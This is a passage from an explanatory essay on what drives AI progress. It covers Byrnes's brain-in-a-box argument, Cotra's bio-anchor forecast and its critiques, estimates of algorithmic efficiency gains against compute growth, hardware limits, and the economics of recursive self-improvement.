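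Recent AI systems offer mixed support for his view. Engineers train them to meet objectives, but GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit his view better, because they made no real progress on open research questions.

### Byrnes's brain in a box

Byrnes makes all three claims in *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025). He thinks there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts from a random state. People with this cortex invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

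By contrast, Byrnes says, existing AI systems can't start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. He expects language models never will. He doesn't argue for this prediction in the essay, but says we will probably find out quite soon.

His estimate of the hardware needed is even lower than the one he gave in 2023. He now guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level intelligence from scratch, as well as run it, with a thousandth of the compute that companies were using to train language models in 2022. If he means models like GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method would need 2 × 10²² FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at full speed would take seven to eight years to do that. This is about half the length of a childhood, so the figure is at least consistent with his idea that the card would do the work of a brain at the same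 speed. But all the doubts about his earlier estimate, especially about memory, apply to this one too.

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields. But he points out that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. A proof that takes centuries to find may be short and elegant. These examples show that a simple discovery can come late, but they don't make it likely that this method exists.

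Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes Flourish, a company with $500 million from investors that hopes to find the brain's core algorithm and run it on a tiny fraction of the compute AI uses now.

Byrnes also argues that existing theories of the cortex must be wrong or incomplete, because simulations built on them do nothing impressive. This doesn't follow if the cortex runs a learning algorithm. A perfect simulation of a newborn's cortex would do nothing impressive either, and neither would a simulation that was too small or had nobody to teach it. Someone might already have written down the right algorithm but need a much larger experiment to recognise it.

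### What large experiments are for

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. He considered this the main lesson of seventy years of AI research. Researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of chess were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving as computers get faster.

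Algorithms still matter on Sutton's view, since search and learning are algorithms. Byrnes could cite Sutton in support, because Sutton recommends a simple learning method that can master anything. The essay counts against trying to write intelligence down rule by rule. It also casts doubt on the discovery claim, because if the best methods are those that improve with more compute, researchers may need a lot of compute to identify them.

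Neural networks are a good example. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used a type of design and a training method that researchers had known since the 1980s. It also had some newer refinements, but its makers' main advantages over earlier researchers were a million labelled photographs and two gaming graphics cards. A sceptic in the 1990s could have looked at essentially the right algorithm and reasonably concluded that it didn't work very well.

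In 2020, researchers at Google tested transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on images. A transformer trained on about a million photographs did worse than older designs of similar size, but one trained on 300 million did better. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller experiment would have wrongly rejected the transformer.

But someone has to have an idea before experiments can test it. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 and reported training its largest version in three and a half days on eight GPUs. This was a modest experiment even then, and it changed the field. The discovery claim is too strong as a general rule, but it is partly true, because researchers can first show the value of a good idea on ordinary hardware.

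### Forecasts from brain compute

If compute were the main obstacle, we should be able to use the growth of hardware to predict when general intelligence will arrive. Moravec tried this in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second, and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would match that speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Virginia Tech built a supercomputer of about that speed in 2003, using 1,100 Apple desktops and around $5 million, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it. However, Moravec's estimate may have been too low, and it covered only running a mind, not the training or experiments needed to produce one.

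Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a more careful attempt in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system as capable as a person, using several biological comparisons that she called anchors. One was the computation a brain does in a lifetime. Another was the computation done by the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution. A third was the compute needed to train a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes. She weighted the anchors, predicted how fast the available compute would grow, and estimated when it would be enough. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

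Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about the technology's dangers, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He argued that we can learn little from a brain's use of a resource about how much a different design will need. By the same reasoning, he said, we could expect intelligent machines as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain uses 20 watts. He also expected people to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. His criticism is fair when the anchors are used to predict what the first general intelligence will need, but it is weaker against using a lifetime's computation as a rough guide to what would be enough, given a method as good as the brain's.

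The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thinks Cotra was right about much of what mattered, including the huge growth in spending on data centres. Her worst mistake was about algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but later measurements put the figure nearer 200 per cent. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods and data, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. If general intelligence required 10¹² times more effective compute, reaching it would take 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Alexander reports that a later version of the model, rerun with the new figures, gives a date of 2030.

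So the forecast failed mainly because better algorithms mattered more than Cotra expected. But they came as a long series of improvements that got more out of the same compute, not as the single insight that Byrnes and Deutsch are waiting for. Alexander says no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had appeared by early 2026. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that general intelligence would come before the 2050s, because if current methods were going to take that long, people would find better ones first.

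*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, takes Yudkowsky's side more firmly. It points to the recent practice of letting a model do much more computation before it answers. Each earlier GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much compute to train as the one before, but GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress therefore no longer came only from the growth in training compute that Cotra had measured. Alexander had considered this change and thought it too small to count as a new paradigm.

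The reply also criticises the averaging of anchors. Someone who multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will usually end up within a factor of about five of the truth, because some of the errors cancel. But this works only if every guess is connected with the answer, and it is hard to see how the computation done by nematodes, which makes up most of the evolutionary anchor, is connected with it. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. In that case the nematodes don't affect the forecast much, but the forecast depends on one guess about the brain. The corrected date of 2030 doesn't independently confirm that guess, since so far it agrees only with what many forecasters already expect.

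## How much progress has come from algorithms and how much from compute

Any new forecast like Cotra's depends on how fast AI methods improve, which is hard to measure. Companies change their algorithms, their training data and the size of their computers at the same time, and a new model's test scores reflect all three. To separate better methods from bigger computers, researchers split effective compute into two factors:

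effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

The efficiency gain is how many times more compute an older method would need to get the same result.

### Reading the gain from two curves

Suppose a company trains networks of several sizes with an old method and a new one, and plots test scores against training compute for each method. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60 per cent and the new one needs 10²³, the efficiency gain at that score is a factor of 10. If the company uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method, its effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, because the old method would have needed that much to do as well.

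On the graph, the gain is the horizontal distance between the two curves. The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies compute by ten. If the curves are parallel on such a graph, the gain is the same for small and large networks. If the newer method's curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute, and measurements on small networks will underestimate the gain for large ones.

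A "method" here includes the choice of training data. People often call the whole gain algorithmic progress, although some of it may come from better data.

### Estimates from released models

Companies rarely publish such curves, so most researchers work backwards from the models that companies have released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

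capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the method is. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family contains four models that Meta trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, so differences within a family should be due to compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models from all companies, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's improvement from compute alone, a company would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell to about a sixth each year.

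The estimated gain is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He picked levels of capability and tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each one. His median estimate was a 16-fold fall each year. Catching up may be easier than leading, because a follower can use distillation, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute.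 But the 3 per cent leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and distillation doesn't help a company reach a level that no model has reached before.

Anson Ho, who led the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The table compares the main estimates, including one from a 2024 paper that Ho also led and one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker in 2025:

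| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Slopes within Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Compute needed for a fixed capability | 16 (best guess 20) | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI review | Ho's overall judgement | 10 | 2 to 50 |

Across all the estimates of yearly efficiency gains that Ho plotted, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times, mainly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so few tests can compare an old model with a new one. With so few models, comparing a single pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency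 improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

The statistical models can use more of the data, but they depend on assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Whitfill showed that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Some estimates cover only pre-training, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of text, while others include some post-training, in which engineers teach it to reason and give useful answers.

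Ho's best guess, which covers both kinds of training, is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He admits that the guess could easily change. It still seems reasonable to think that efficiency improves several-fold each year, because different ways of estimating the rate agree on at least that much. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does far better on a well-known set of exam questions, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

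But an efficiency gain of 10 times a year is hard to reconcile with the changes engineers have made. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At that rate, its method should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have broadly similar designs.

### Small improvements and two large ones

Ho estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to try to account for this gain one innovation at a time.

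The researchers used ablation, which means replacing one component of a network with an older version and measuring how much more compute the network needs to predict text equally well. They tested several components, including how the network keeps track of word order, how it keeps its internal numbers within a workable range, and how training adjusts its connections. Most of these changes had each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so that multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

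Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for three things they hadn't tested. Better data might contribute a factor of 3, better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, a factor of 2. These raise the combined factor to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

These ablations used very small networks, so the missing gains might appear only at larger sizes. To test this, the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading kind of language network before 2017, at a range of sizes. The largest transformer had 29 million adjustable numbers. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at earlier words. The researchers then measured each network's error in predicting new text. Some of this error is unavoidable,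 because nobody can always guess the next word. A tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable part by about 19 per cent for the transformers and 14 per cent for the LSTMs, so the transformers' advantage grew with compute. By contrast, a transformer with components from around 2017 improved with compute at almost the same rate as a modern one.

In an earlier version of these results, cited by Epoch AI, the gain from LSTM to modern transformer was 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. Between those points, the gain grew about 2.6 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Reaching 10²³ FLOP, roughly the size of a notable training run in 2024, takes about six and a half more tenfold increases. If the pattern holds, the gain grows another 520 times, to about 14,000. Epoch gets more than 20,000 by extending the fitted line, which doesn't pass exactly through both points.

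This would explain nearly all of the 22,000, but it relies on extrapolating to networks trained with 100,000 to a million times more compute than any in the study. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest with LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷. Nobody knows whether the pattern holds that far. In a revised version of the paper, the two measured gains are slightly higher, at 7.9 and 29, yet the total for 2023 falls to 3,360. Changing the difference between the two slopes by up to 25 per cent moves that total to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000.

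The other large innovation was a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger networks. By their rule, a company with 100 times more compute would make its network about 29 times bigger and use only 3.5 times more text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, so the company should make each about 10 times larger. The old rule wastes little compute on small networks but more and more as networks grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it had made training 3.7 times more compute-efficient by 2023, if companies had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

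The revised total gain is a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing 3.7 and everything else combined 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and by that measure the switch and the rebalancing account for 88 per cent of the gain.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. If efficiency also grew by a factor of 10 a year, as Ho guesses, better methods would account for about 62 per cent of the growth in effective compute, again comparing logarithms. Their share would be 33 per cent at the low end of Ho's range, a factor of 2 a year, and 73 per cent at the high end, a factor of 50.

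Dividing progress between algorithms and compute makes sense only if the two contribute independently. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, much of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may come from one old idea that helps more as companies build bigger computers. Anyone still training networks with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of only about 20 from better algorithms since 2012, less than they gained from ordinary hardware improvements over a similar period.

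The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. If a company trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute, its efficiency would rise by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stay at twice that of ordinary transformers. A steady trend in past estimates is therefore weak evidence that people will keep finding better algorithms.

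Both Sutton and Byrnes could find support here, since one new design produced most of the gain, but only because companies kept adding compute.

### Better data

Better data could also explain why efficiency seems to rise so fast. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Epoch AI cites, argues that most of the progress comes from better data. Early language models learned from raw web pages, full of menus, adverts and repeated text. Companies now filter that text heavily and add synthetic data, which they generate with other models to teach particular skills. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds.

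Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, so their results can't rule this out. They cite a large 2024 comparison of training datasets. Its makers claimed a tenfold gain for their new dataset but found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. Ho adds that some studies still found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. He concludes that data and scale both matter, but that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain.

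The explanation based on scale does not fit GPT-5 well. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch researchers think it probably took less compute to train. On Ho and colleagues' measure of model capability, it scored 2.65 to GPT-4.5's 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress among the best models. An algorithm that works better at larger scales can't explain an improvement made without more compute, so better data and post-training are more likely causes.

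But compute may also have contributed in ways the training figure leaves out, such as the extra computation GPT-5 can do before it answers. By one estimate, early reasoning models did as well on some tests as ordinary models with ten times the training compute. The figure can also leave out the compute used to produce synthetic data, which a larger model may have written.

### Whether hardware is reaching its limits

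If better methods give their full benefit only with more compute, progress could slow when hardware stops improving. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers (2025) argues that people who expect general intelligence have neglected what he calls "the physical reality of computation". He is well placed to judge because he developed widely used ways of running networks with less precise numbers, which save memory and time. He left efficiency research in 2024, partly because he thought it was reaching diminishing returns.

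Dan Fu replied a week later. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his post, the latest training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a trained model often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu also expects gains from arithmetic with only four bits per number, and from clusters of more than 100,000 new chips that had not yet produced any released models. He has a commercial interest in the answer, since he is a vice-president at Together AI, which sells computing for AI, and his team writes the software that gets more work out of each chip.

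Fu's figure of 20 per cent is a good reason to think that companies can get more from the chips they have. But even perfect use of those chips would give only five times as much compute, a one-time gain equal to about fourteen months of growth at 4.1 times a year. It is unclear how much of the waste better software could remove. If chips are idle mainly because data arrives slowly from memory, the low figure supports Dettmers as much as Fu.

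A limit on future chips wouldn't establish the claim in Dettmers's title. If Carlsmith's preferred estimate of the brain's computation is right, a single present-day accelerator can already do as much computation as the brain, and the obstacle is something other than computing speed. Models released in the following nine months also did much better on the tests described earlier, so a hardware shortage had not yet stopped progress.

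Dettmers's later work shows how far a small group can get with few chips. In January 2026, he described how five researchers with 32 graphics processors built an AI system for programming. Their best method was to pick a random function in a working program and tell a language model that there was a bug somewhere downstream of it. Usually there wasn't, but the model found something to improve, and a record of its work became training data for a smaller model. A user can train the smaller model on a private collection of code, with a couple of days on one processor or the equivalent, until it matches or beats the larger model on that code. This is a large gain from cheap data, but only on a narrow task, and it relies on a larger model that somebody else paid to train.

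### Whether AI could improve itself without more compute

A faster route to better methods might be to have AI systems do the research. If each improvement made the systems better researchers, progress could speed up even on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

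- **The return to research.** Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and put this number at 6.5. One more point therefore takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point increases effective research effort, and almost nobody has measured it.

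If the first two numbers are 1 and 6.5, the third must be at least 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher has to make research about 15 per cent more productive. If the gain is smaller, each round of improvement contributes less to the next, and the acceleration dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is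 probably too high, but they also think the effect of each point is growing.

The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a 2026 survey of technical workers, the effect is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold at either rate of efficiency growth. The calculation helps identify what companies should measure, but it can't be used yet to determine whether an acceleration has begun.

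A shortage of compute could also hold automated researchers back. They would need compute for experiments, which used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, compared with 10 per cent for the final training of its models. Small experiments cannot always replace large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other ideas may work well only at large scale, as transformers did with images.

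Even a brilliant new algorithm might need more training compute to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithm, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever is smaller. If T is 5, raising A from 3 to 5 raises capability from 15 to 25. Raising A further, to 100, adds nothing unless T also increases.

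The real limit may be less strict. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that work on computers of a fixed size, and automated researchers could join the search. Ho thinks such ideas are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more already. He leans against a dramatic acceleration, but gives about a 15 per cent chance to one as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency in one year.

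AI research might also accelerate without making AI systems more generally intelligent. Automated researchers are likely to do best on tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as making a program run faster. The systems they build could become much better at these tasks without becoming better at work where success is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think that such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. They add that a narrow system trying to raise its score on a test might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, and that its progress could then quickly become much broader.
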